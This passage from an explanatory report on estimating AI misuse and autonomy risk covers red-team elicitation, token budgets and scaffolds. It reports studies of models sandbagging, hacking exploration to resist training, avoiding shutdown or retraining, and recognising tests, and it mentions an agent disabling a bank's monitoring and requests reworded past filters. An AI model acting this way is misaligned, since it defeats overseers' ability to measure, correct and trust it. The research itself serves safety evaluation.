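$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,j(x_i),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe model give to an answer, and $j$ is 1 if a judge rates the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The fraction corrects for the unsafe model's bias. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model over and over, and it covers any harmful answer, where Jones and colleagues mostly relied on one fixed sentence. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a small model with a version that has lost its refusals, measure how often the blends comply, and extrapolate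 back to the original. They also suggest that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may reflect how much the prompts in a collection differ more than how a model's answers vary in a given situation. If so, it may not carry over to a different collection of prompts.

These methods start from chosen prompts, whereas the autonomy chain needs a rate for ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimate that rate more directly. At OpenAI, they took real conversations with an older model, removed its last answer and had the new model write a replacement. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. The largest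 error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. For that release, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model, although they did better on the behaviours whose rates had changed most.

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If each of the 50 million daily runs were a single message, behaviour just below that limit would occur almost 250 times a day. To measure rarer behaviour, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias afterwards. But they warn that this could fail if a new model has tools it would have no reason to use in the old conversations.

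## What testers' failure to elicit a capability shows about attackers

Before a model is released, nobody can observe how likely attackers are to find a working elicitation method. Developers therefore pay testers to look for one, and if the testers find nothing, a developer may conclude that attackers won't either. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument, meaning an argument that a model can't do the harmful thing even without safeguards. They wrote that developers largely relied on such arguments, openly or implicitly, to show that their models were safe.

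### The argument and its premises

Redwood Research uses the term human-bounding elicitation for testing meant to set an upper limit on what a human adversary could get out of a model. Generalization-bounding elicitation instead concerns what the model might do if inputs in deployment trigger dangerous behaviour. In human-bounding elicitation, the testers must be at least as dangerous as the people they stand in for. In one example, a developer hires 100 full-time contractors to stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all such terrorists combined, and each is probably more skilled.

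The full argument runs as follows.

1. The testers looked for a way to elicit the capability and found none.
2. They are at least as skilled and well resourced as the attackers they stand in for.
3. They have at least as much access to the model and to anything else that would help.
4. Nothing important will change before the next test.
5. So the attackers won't elicit the capability before then.

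Testers who match the attackers in skill, resources and access can find any input the attackers can. The attackers' best result, $H_m$, is therefore probably no higher than the testers' best, but the testers may have missed an input they were capable of finding.

Suppose a prompt exists that would make Larch 1 produce an attack, and each of the 100 contractors has a 3% chance of finding it. If they search independently, the chance that they all miss it is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. If they all work from one list of techniques, and there is a 30% chance that the list lacks the idea they need, the chance that they all miss it is at least 30%, however many contractors there are.

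### How much a failed search proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula that we can apply to attackers. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the testers succeed if attackers could elicit the capability, and $q_0$ the chance that they succeed if attackers could not. A failed search multiplies the odds that attackers could do it by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

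Kaur gives the example of a campaign with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, where one failure divides the odds that attackers could elicit the capability by nine. A developer who initially put the probability at 50% should lower it to 10%. If the testers were weaker and $q_1$ were only 0.3, the probability should fall only to 44%. Skilled testers can also replace much routine testing. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts, used to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000, would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence as that one campaign.

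The premises about skill, access and stable conditions amount to assuming that $q_1$ is close to 1. Experiments with hidden abilities, such as *The Elicitation Game*, are one way to check this. On its code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability. A team that relied on prompting alone would have had a $q_1$ near zero there, even though prompting worked on multiple-choice questions.

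Outsiders can't estimate $q_1$ unless the developer describes both the search and the attackers it is meant to match, and published policies can be vague about the attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one policy a score of 75% for matching its elicitation to attackers' efforts, but called for more detail on the resources the policy assumed attackers had.

### Whether testers use good enough scaffolds

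A tester with a poor scaffold may be much weaker than an attacker with a good one. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which one model's success rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the scaffold. The researchers who made that comparison also built a program that searches for better scaffolds automatically. With an openly available model, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, all of which the vendor confirmed. The work used 192 graphics processors for a week, which would cost about $65,000 at an illustrative $2 per processor-hour. A criminal gang might be able to afford that, but most lone amateurs could not.

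However, the range from 20% to 80% includes bad scaffolds that a competent tester would avoid. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with two commercial coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. It measured the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. METR resampled the results many times to allow for chance. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex with GPT-5 beat METR's more elaborate scaffold in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

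This is reassuring about testers' scaffolds, but METR ran the tools without a user present. Companies design these tools for a user who checks in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when no one was there to reply. An attacker would be present and could correct a bad plan halfway through.

Scaffolds may affect cost more than success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by at most eight percentage points but changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and users usually pay by the token. At that extreme, an attacker with $50 and an economical scaffold could get as far as a tester who spent $2,000 with a wasteful one.

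Developers can also bring in outsiders to elicit capabilities. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, opened two hacking contests to teams that used AI. These teams reached the top 5% in a contest with 400 teams and the top 10% in one with 8,000, for a total of $7,500 in prizes. This shows that good elicitation can be cheap. It doesn't show that outsiders are better at it than a developer's own staff, because the AI teams were ranked against human teams. Petrov and Volkov recommend regular bounties for elicitation. Bounties would suit hacking puzzles better than topics such as nerve agents, where a successful entry would itself be dangerous.

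### Whether testers spend enough

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, and a low limit can hide what the model can do. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used software that summarised earlier work so the model could keep going. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

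These long runs cost about $10 each on average, and none cost more than $60. A tester who stops at 2 million tokens may therefore be spending less than a hobbyist would. Attackers can also afford many failures. If one $10 run in 20 succeeds, a success costs $200 on average.

Token budgets have a large effect on time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses a stricter version of the measure, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first. AISI's test *The Last Ones* simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

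The gains are much smaller in some other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five sets of tasks unrelated to hacking. Compared with testers' usual budgets, this raised scores by about 12 percentage points on difficult mathematics and on expert-level academic questions, but by 1.3 points or less on two sets of programming tasks and one of medical questions. The difference is partly because testers already allow large budgets for the programming tasks. That doesn't explain the medical result, since the usual budget for those questions is tiny. METR also saw little change when it quadrupled Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens.

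Both extra tokens and repeated attempts help more when good answers are easy to recognise. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task with and without telling the model whether each of its answers was right. On the academic questions, larger token budgets added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

The researchers also counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right. When they instead counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the task sets. The drop was largest on the medical questions, where models often replaced a correct answer with a worse one. Tests scored by the best answer may therefore exaggerate what a model could do for a novice in biology, who wouldn't know which answer to trust.

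### Whether testers have equal access

Developers usually have better access to their own models than attackers do. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers test versions with reduced refusals and sometimes fine-tune them for the dangerous skill. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) recommends going further for models that outsiders can retrain. If a capability doesn't appear even after reinforcement learning, in which the model practises a task and training rewards its successes, that is stronger evidence of safety than a failure with prompts alone, provided the model isn't sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

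Outside testers may have only the public version of a model, which gives them less access than a thief who steals its parameters would have. Governments may also have useful data that no tester can get. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a private database of software vulnerabilities. Testers who trained Larch 1 on public examples had concluded that it couldn't find new flaws in the unpacking program, but an intelligence agency might fine-tune it to do so using thousands of unpublished flaws.

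Attackers also have reason to keep better elicitation methods secret. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive, so even testers who want to cooperate may be unable to share everything they know.

An attacker can also combine models from several companies. The Frontier Model Forum describes a pair in which one model is good at ideas but bad at practical details, while the other is the opposite. Each might fail a test that the two would pass together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that tests of chemical and biological risk generally assess one tool at a time, and that it is unclear whether these tests underestimate or overestimate the danger.

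### What can change after the test

Elicitation methods often improve quickly once a model is public. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have brought out hidden capabilities many times, sometimes long after a model's release. Falling prices have a similar effect, even without new methods. If the price per token drops by 90%, an attacker who could afford 5 million tokens can afford 50 million.

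Developers may also update the model itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports on a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In AISI's tests, the earlier version completed *The Last Ones* in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, a difference that could be luck with so few attempts. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Failure to elicit a capability from one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if the name stays the same.

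The problem is worst for models whose parameters anyone can download. Redwood Research says that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". Testers can still try each new elicitation method as researchers publish it, but if one works, the developer can't withdraw the copies that people have downloaded. The premise that nothing important will change would therefore have to hold for as long as people use the model.

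### Repeated tests, safety margins and forecasts

Redwood Research's answer to changing conditions is to repeat the tests as methods improve, which works as long as the parameters stay secure on the developer's servers. Between tests, the developer needs a safety margin. Suppose a model's measured time horizon is $M$, better elicitation available today would multiply it by $g$, and new methods double what people can get from the model every $d$ months. If the next test is $\Delta$ months away and tasks of length $T$ would be dangerous, the developer needs

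$$M \times g \times 2^{\Delta/d} < T.$$

AISI's results imply a $g$ of about 7 for a test limited to 2.5 million tokens, since the larger budget raised the horizon from 2 hours to 14. Suppose that new methods double the horizon once a year and that the developer tests every six months. A model that scores 2 hours today could then reach about 20 hours before the next test. If 16-hour tasks were dangerous, a result of 2 hours would leave too small a margin, even though it is only an eighth of that length.

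The doubling time in this example is invented. AISI estimated that hacking horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, but that figure compares successive models, so it includes improvements in training. The right value of $g$ also changes over time, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI's trend for the past year's models is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A margin based on last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's.

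A simple check in METR's protocol for whether elicitation was good enough is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. METR also suggests a very cautious limit of a one-hour time horizon, below which it considers a model's release unlikely to create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The best models are now well past one hour on AISI's hacking tasks, even with the small token budget. The comparison is rough because the two organisations use different tasks and success rates, but a developer whose model exceeds the limit can't rely on its wide safety margin.

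Developers could use forecasts to estimate how much margin they need. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises success on hacking tasks by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. At that rate, about 5.4 points per doubling, we might expect about 41% with 200 million tokens. The forecast would be too high if the gains levelled off first, and too low if someone invented a better scaffold. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, and to find the smallest budget beyond which more tokens don't help a model solve harder tasks.

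### Which attackers the argument covers

Testers' failure to elicit a capability is good evidence that lone amateurs using a model hosted by its developer will fail too. The developer can easily outspend these amateurs and can give its testers a version that doesn't refuse. But amateurs can copy methods from more skilled people, so the testers have to match the best method available to the public and keep doing so after release. A team that runs a fixed list of prompts with 2 million tokens each doesn't meet that standard, even if it employs 100 people.

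Testers' failure to elicit a capability is weaker evidence about organised criminals, who may have months and tens of thousands of dollars to spend on one target. A developer could match that effort, but many tests don't. McFadyen and colleagues compared ten models on AISI's hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Even that unusually generous limit was too low to show how much a richer attacker could get from the models.

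Testers' failure to elicit a capability is weak evidence that a government couldn't elicit it, because governments may have private data, secret methods and possibly stolen parameters. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting capability thresholds low enough that a model would still be safe if someone improved it somewhat beyond its tested level. That can work for a model far below the danger level, but a developer can't measure how much improvement a government could achieve.

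## What testers' failure shows about a model acting on its own

Suppose the company behind Larch 2 builds a successor, Larch 3, and its best testers spend a month failing to make it attack the unpacking program. If the testers are more skilled and better funded than amateur attackers, their failure is good evidence that amateurs will fail too. It doesn't necessarily show that Larch 3 won't attack the program by accident while making it run faster, even though it may seem that if experts can't get an attack out of the model, a programmer who isn't trying won't get one either.

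### The argument that one test covers both threats

Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. Strong elicitation finds the model's ceiling, the best it can do at a dangerous task.
2. A model acting on its own can't exceed its ceiling.
3. So if the ceiling is below the danger level, neither attackers nor the model itself will reach that level, and one test covers both threats.

The word "ceiling" changes its meaning between the first two statements. Statement 2 is true if the ceiling is the best result the model would achieve on any input at all. But testers find only the best result on the inputs they tried. Let $\hat{H}$ be that result, and let $s_m(p)$ again be the probability that a run starting from input $p$ ends in the dangerous result. The conclusion about the model acting alone requires

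$$s_m(p) \le \hat{H}$$

for every input $p$ that the model meets in use.

A developer can defend a similar claim about attackers by comparing their skill, money and access with the testers'. When a model acts on its own, there is no attacker to compare. Its behavior during the test may have caused the low score, and the model may behave differently when it is working on a task. If Larch 3 writes bad attack code for anyone who asks, attackers will do as badly as the testers did. But it might still write good attack code unasked if the code would help it finish a job, and the test would not reveal this.

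### How a model could exceed its tested ceiling

The best-known way is sandbagging, which doesn't require a plan. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could cause it by mistake. An attempt to delete dangerous knowledge may only hide it, and training a model not to refuse may remove open refusals but leave a habit of giving poor answers.

A model might also underperform because it recognises the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. But suspicion alone may not change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety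 tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, although we would expect models on their best behaviour to do better there. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and true and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. These tests measured how safely the models behaved, so they don't rule out sandbagging on tests of ability.

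A model may also succeed by a method that no human would think to suggest. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* gives the example of a developer who trains a model to imitate human hackers and finds that it fails. The model might have succeeded by dividing up the problem in its own way. AI agents already work differently from people in some respects. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts.

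Finally, a model may learn something during a long task that no test brings out. The agent in the bank example found a way to switch off the monitoring only after months of work on the bank's systems, and testers can rarely run a model for that long. Training may not help either, because a model trained on tasks lasting a few days may also be good at learning over a month, and the developer would then have no practical way to train it to show that skill on demand.

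### What fine-tuning can establish

Human testers can stand in for attackers, but generalization-bounding elicitation is about the model's own behaviour in deployment. Here the stand-in is a version of the model that is at least as dangerous as the original could turn out to be in use. The developer usually makes it by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task, and then measures how well it does on similar tasks that it hasn't seen. A low score supports a conclusion about deployment under three conditions:

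- If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also does so on the training tasks. Otherwise training has nothing to correct.
- The training penalises underperformance. This requires demonstrations or grades good enough to show that the model is working below its real level.
- Training removes the underperformance that it penalises, and the improvement carries over to the test tasks.

The first condition can fail by chance. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five chosen at random and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test half, and training may not have changed how the model performs on it.

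The second depends on who supplies the demonstrations. According to Redwood Research, fine-tuning on demonstrations should bring a model up to at least the lower of two levels:

$$\text{performance after fine-tuning} \ge \min(d, i),$$

where $d$ is the level of the demonstrations and $i$ is the level at which the model is able to imitate them. If a model still plays chess worse than a grandmaster after training on grandmasters' games, it probably couldn't play at that level before. If it now plays as well as a grandmaster, it may have been better than one all along, because the games could bring out only grandmaster-level play. The hacking example shows the limits of $i$, since a model that is bad at imitating human hackers may be good at hacking.

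### Interference with training and more ordinary failures

The third condition could fail if a model interferes with its own training. *When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) sorts tests by what testers must assume about such interference. In a test without fine-tuning, they must assume that the model isn't gaming the test, because nothing penalises it for a deliberately wrong answer. Disguising the test may not work, because a cautious model could treat every situation as a test until it saw evidence that testers can't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor.

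If the tester fine-tunes the model by reinforcement learning, Hubinger's key assumption is that there is no exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying the actions that training would reward so that training never reinforces them. If the tester uses supervised fine-tuning, with correct examples drawn from the same source as the test questions, the assumption is that there is no gradient hacking, where a model thinks in ways that steer how training changes its parameters. For example, it might commit itself to failing badly if training alters its goals, which would push training towards leaving those goals alone. Hubinger considers gradient hacking so difficult that we can probably trust supervised fine-tuning until models are well beyond human ability.

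*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* gives indirect evidence for that view in current models. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning.) Researchers have tried to build models whose safety properties survive further training. One method, TAR, directly searches for parameters that resist fine-tuning, but several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo its effect. A model trying to resist training on its own has fewer tools than its developers, so it should find this even harder. The argument covers only AI of about human level and fine-tuning on questions with known answers, and better methods of resistance may still appear.

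However, fine-tuning can also fail when the model does nothing to interfere. The developer may have only a few demonstrations, the demonstrators may be less capable than the model, or the model may be bad at imitating them. If the model underperforms only on rare occasions, correcting this barely improves its training score, so training may leave the problem in place, which is serious if a single success in a thousand attempts would be dangerous. For current models, these ordinary failures deserve more attention than gradient hacking, because some of them have already appeared in experiments with models that weren't resisting training.

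### Experiments with hidden abilities

Researchers can check an elicitation method by hiding an ability in a model and seeing whether the method recovers it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The main tasks were writing programs, solving math problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

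On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. But recovery depended heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models surpassed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden level, no matter how many answers they trained on. A developer would face the same problem with a model that is better at a dangerous task than anyone available to demonstrate it.

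Reinforcement learning needs a way to grade answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden ability to write programs and explain mistakes, but did worse on mathematics. The locked model imitated a weak model that was very bad at mathematics, so there were few correct answers to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to recover than the ones they hid, because a password is a simple rule and they had trained their models to be good at the tasks before hiding the ability.

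In these experiments and in *The Elicitation Game*, the researchers knew which models had hidden capabilities. Taylor and colleagues removed that advantage by setting two teams against each other. A red team prepared five models, two of which, called Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other three were benign, though the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

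The blue team first spent 160 hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal signals. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models and recommended releasing only Cedar, which was sandbagging. Cedar made no suspicious mistakes because the red team had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model. Yew, one of the benign models, was the small model that the blue team had received as a trusted reference, with added layers that did nothing. The blue team estimated a 95% chance that Yew was sandbagging.

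The blue team then had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models. A single correct demonstration raised Cedar's scores sharply, and the team caught Cedar. The team didn't have time to train any model on the hacking tasks, the only ones where Oak underperformed, and it dropped its earlier, correct suspicion of Oak. Its final score was two out of five. Later analysis showed that one demonstration would have recovered Oak's hidden ability too.

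The blue team did badly at detecting sandbagging, but a developer that only wants an upper limit on a model's capability doesn't have to detect it. The developer can fine-tune every model on the dangerous task and use the higher score, which gives the same limit whether or not the model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now. Training on tasks other than the tested ones worked less well, and training models not to refuse had no effect on sandbagging. The experiment was small, with one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice round. The researchers also caution that models that sandbag for their own reasons may be harder to elicit than password-locked ones.

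### Models that avoid exploring in training

In the password experiments, the locked models imitated weaker ones and did nothing to resist reinforcement learning. *Exploration Hacking* describes a model, Qwen3-14B, that researchers trained to underperform deliberately. On programming tasks, it passed about 65% of the checks normally and about 20% when its input contained a cue that it was in a safety test. Reinforcement learning did not close the gap in the most strongly trained version. On biology questions, where the model could use a search tool, reinforcement learning made it better at questions without the cue and worse at questions with it, even though correct answers earned a reward in both cases.

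Resistance didn't always work. When models answered the same kind of biology questions without the search tool, reinforcement learning raised one underperforming model's score from 25%, the level of guessing, to more than 50%, while the score of a model with a different strategy didn't change. Training was harder to resist on tasks that gave partial credit, because it could reinforce the answers that scored better. A monitoring model that saw only the outputs could also reliably distinguish the resisting models from truly weak ones, which the blue team had failed to do with Cedar.

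Supervised fine-tuning on correct examples quickly reversed the underperformance. On the biology questions with the search tool, ten training steps raised accuracy with the cue present from 80% to 98%. The programming tasks took about 100 steps, using good answers selected from a smaller model. Developers can therefore sometimes get adequate demonstrations from a weaker model that they trust. For tasks that no weaker model or human can complete, they have to rely mostly on reinforcement learning. Hubinger suggests fine-tuning on weak examples first and then using reinforcement learning to reach a higher level. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a similar combination often reached high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

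The researchers had trained these models to resist, so they also looked for resistance in models without such training. In one experiment, they told models in the prompt that a high score on dangerous biology questions would lead to shutdown or retraining. With little further information, most models answered honestly or withheld dangerous knowledge, and few reasoned about how to avoid being changed by training. When the researchers also encouraged strategic thinking and supplied a plan for underperforming, accuracy fell by up to about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

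In a more realistic version, 12 models could discover facts about their training by reading files. A judge model classified 17.9% of responses as exploration hacking when the files gave the least information, and 23.3% when they gave the most. Those rates are high enough to worry a tester, although the researchers had planted the files. Many models reasoned about their training and then didn't underperform, so *Exploration Hacking* concludes that they lack the propensity more than the ability. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may differ in both.

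### When the elicited ceiling is too high

Elicitation can also make a model look more dangerous on its own than it is. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability only if some "reasonable" prompt elicits it, meaning a prompt that doesn't effectively supply the capability. To test whether a model can translate French words into English, we can reasonably ask it to imitate a professional translator, but we can't paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

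The expert's prompt for Larch 1 is somewhere between the two, because it supplies the method for finding the flaw but doesn't reveal the flaw itself. In the earlier example, Larch 1 produced an attack 10,000 times as often with this prompt as in ordinary runs, so its elicited score would greatly overstate the risk of an accident.

Fine-tuning can overshoot in a similar way. Fine-tuning on one demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by about 36 percentage points, while its password raised it by only 13, so much of the gain was probably ability that Oak would not have shown without the training. The same method raised a benign model's score on difficult science questions by ten points. It also brought most of the models close to a perfect score at tic-tac-toe, because their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the moves from the demonstration.

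Such overestimates make it harder to decide which models need restrictions. Larch 1 and Larch 2 have the same ceiling, so a developer that looks only at ceilings will treat them alike. It may restrict both, then relax the restrictions on both when Larch 1 causes no trouble. Testers could tell them apart by repeating the task with less and less help. They might start with the expert's full prompt, then ask only for a security review, and finally make the programmer's plain request for a faster program. Larch 1 would stop finding the flaw after the first few reductions in help, while Larch 2 would sometimes find it even with the plain request.

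### The case for using the ceiling as a cautious limit

Many developers may still prefer to assume that a model will do on its own whatever testers can make it do. Overestimating the risk loses them some money and convenience, but underestimating it could end in disaster. It is also easier to find the most that testers can make a model do than to measure how often it does something rare, which can take millions of test runs. That rate may change as soon as customers give the model new tools or new kinds of work, while the upper limit found by testers already allows for some inputs more dangerous than today's.

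Hubinger gives another reason. A deceptive model could easily fake good intentions by behaving well whenever it suspected a test, but it would have trouble hiding an ability if it were fine-tuned on the task in question. On this basis, he sketches a simple policy. If a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, the developer can go ahead. If it could, the developer also has to find out whether it would ever try.

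The cautious limit is only as reliable as the elicitation used to set it. If a task takes a few hours and people can demonstrate it well, a developer can fine-tune the model on good examples, allow a large token budget and have some confidence in a low score. For work that lasts months, or that no human can do, a low score after the same effort is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, so the developer needs a much wider safety margin.

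The limit also stops being useful once a model's ceiling is above the danger level. In 2023, Hubinger thought tests of capability were mostly sufficient, because few models could have caused a catastrophe even if they had tried. In hacking, the best models can now complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. We can't infer from such a model's high ceiling whether it would attack a network once in 10 runs or once in 10 million. Better fine-tuning won't help, because it measures what a model can do after training on the task, not how often the original model would do it unasked. The developer has to estimate that rate from the model's behaviour in realistic work, where a model that recognises tests can most easily mislead.

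## Unskilled users whose model does the eliciting for them

A model that can find a dangerous method on its own can do so for a person who doesn't know how to ask for it. Suppose a teenager with a grudge against a hospital gets access to Larch 2. He can't program, and he types only "find me a way into computers that run this unpacking program". Larch 2 lists the places where the program relies on numbers from the file it is unpacking, tests what happens when those numbers are false, and has a working attack by morning. With Larch 1, he would have needed the security expert's prompt.

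This is misuse because the teenager chose the harm, and he still has to get past any refusals. But the model supplied the method, in effect writing the expert's prompt for itself.

The person may not want to attack anyone. A student might type the same request out of curiosity and post the resulting file online to show what Larch 2 can do. Anyone who downloads the file can then use it in an attack.

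### Misuse estimates that rely on a shortage of experts

In the earlier estimate of two hospital attacks a year, 40 of the 200 attackers found a working prompt, and 5% of those 40 managed the rest of the plot. Suppose those 40 were the only attackers with security training, and the other 160 could not have found a working prompt for Larch 1. The estimate is then low partly because few attackers are trained.

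If Larch 2 turns a plain request into a working attack 90% of the time, 144 of the 160 untrained attackers will get one. How much this matters depends on the rest of the plot:

- If untrained attackers manage the rest only 1% of the time, because they don't know how to stay unnoticed in a network, the total rises from 2 attacks to 3.4.
- If Larch 2 handles those steps too, and untrained attackers do as well as trained ones, the total is 9.2.
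- If the ease of all this then attracts another 200 untrained people, the total is 18.2.

The same improvement in the model can therefore multiply the estimate by less than two or by as much as nine. A lack of skill often lowers several factors in the chain, and one model can raise all of them at once.

### Three skills that trials tend to combine

Someone who wants to misuse a model may need to get it to comply, get its best work, and carry out its advice in the physical world. Trials in which novices use a model often measure two or three of these skills together. A co-author of the largest biology trial, writing for METR (2026), points out that such trials measure a model's maximum capability combined with participants' ability to use it. The trials may therefore underestimate the risk if people are slow to learn how to use AI, or if others later build tools that make the model easier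 to use.

### Getting the model to comply

In mid-2025, getting a model to comply seems to have taken little skill. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people without biology training several leading models to use on computer-based tasks relevant to biological weapons. Of those with access to the models, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty with the safeguards. That figure would include anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it, so it may overstate how easy it was to get the models to comply.

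Anthropic has since given Claude Opus 5.5 stronger safeguards. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a routine research question about preparing clinical samples, which Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered it, as did four leading models whose parameters anyone can download. An expert scored the best downloadable models' answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. The test used only one harmless question and one grader, but it illustrates the general problem that a company can make only its own models refuse.

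Refusals can also change over time. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), by the biosecurity research group SecureBio, follows models' responses to 542 biology prompts. Most models behaved about the same over a month of tests, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts jumped from about 37% to 57%.

Another model can rephrase a request for the user, as one did in experiments by Angell and colleagues. They tested the rewordings on small models, and large hosted models often have separate filters that a rewording would also have to get past.

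Getting a model with public parameters to comply takes little skill in any field. This may be getting harder with the strongest hosted models, at least in biology. A developer can also restrict who uses a model, as Anthropic did when it first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers.

### Getting the model's best work

Medicine provides a clear example of people getting much less from a model than it can do. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and participants had to say what was wrong and what to do about it. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* reports the results for three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and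 Command R+, all of which date from 2024:

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

Among the 1,298 participants in Britain, those with AI did no better than a control group that used ordinary resources such as internet searches. Many of the AI users didn't know what information the model needed. Small differences in wording also changed the advice they got. One person with symptoms of a life-threatening brain haemorrhage mentioned the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised going to hospital. Another described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the model advised lying down in a dark room.

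The models did so well alone partly because they worked from the doctors' written scenarios. These already contained the important symptoms, so the doctors had in effect done the eliciting. A model that asked the right follow-up questions could do much of the eliciting itself, so the gap may be smaller with newer models. The participants also had less reason to persist than someone planning an attack.

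Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit from AI in biology. They recruited ten people from non-scientific fields and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%, and novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests where the two could be compared. AI didn't help novices on one long virology task, perhaps because everyone had received the key paper, which left less for the AI to contribute.

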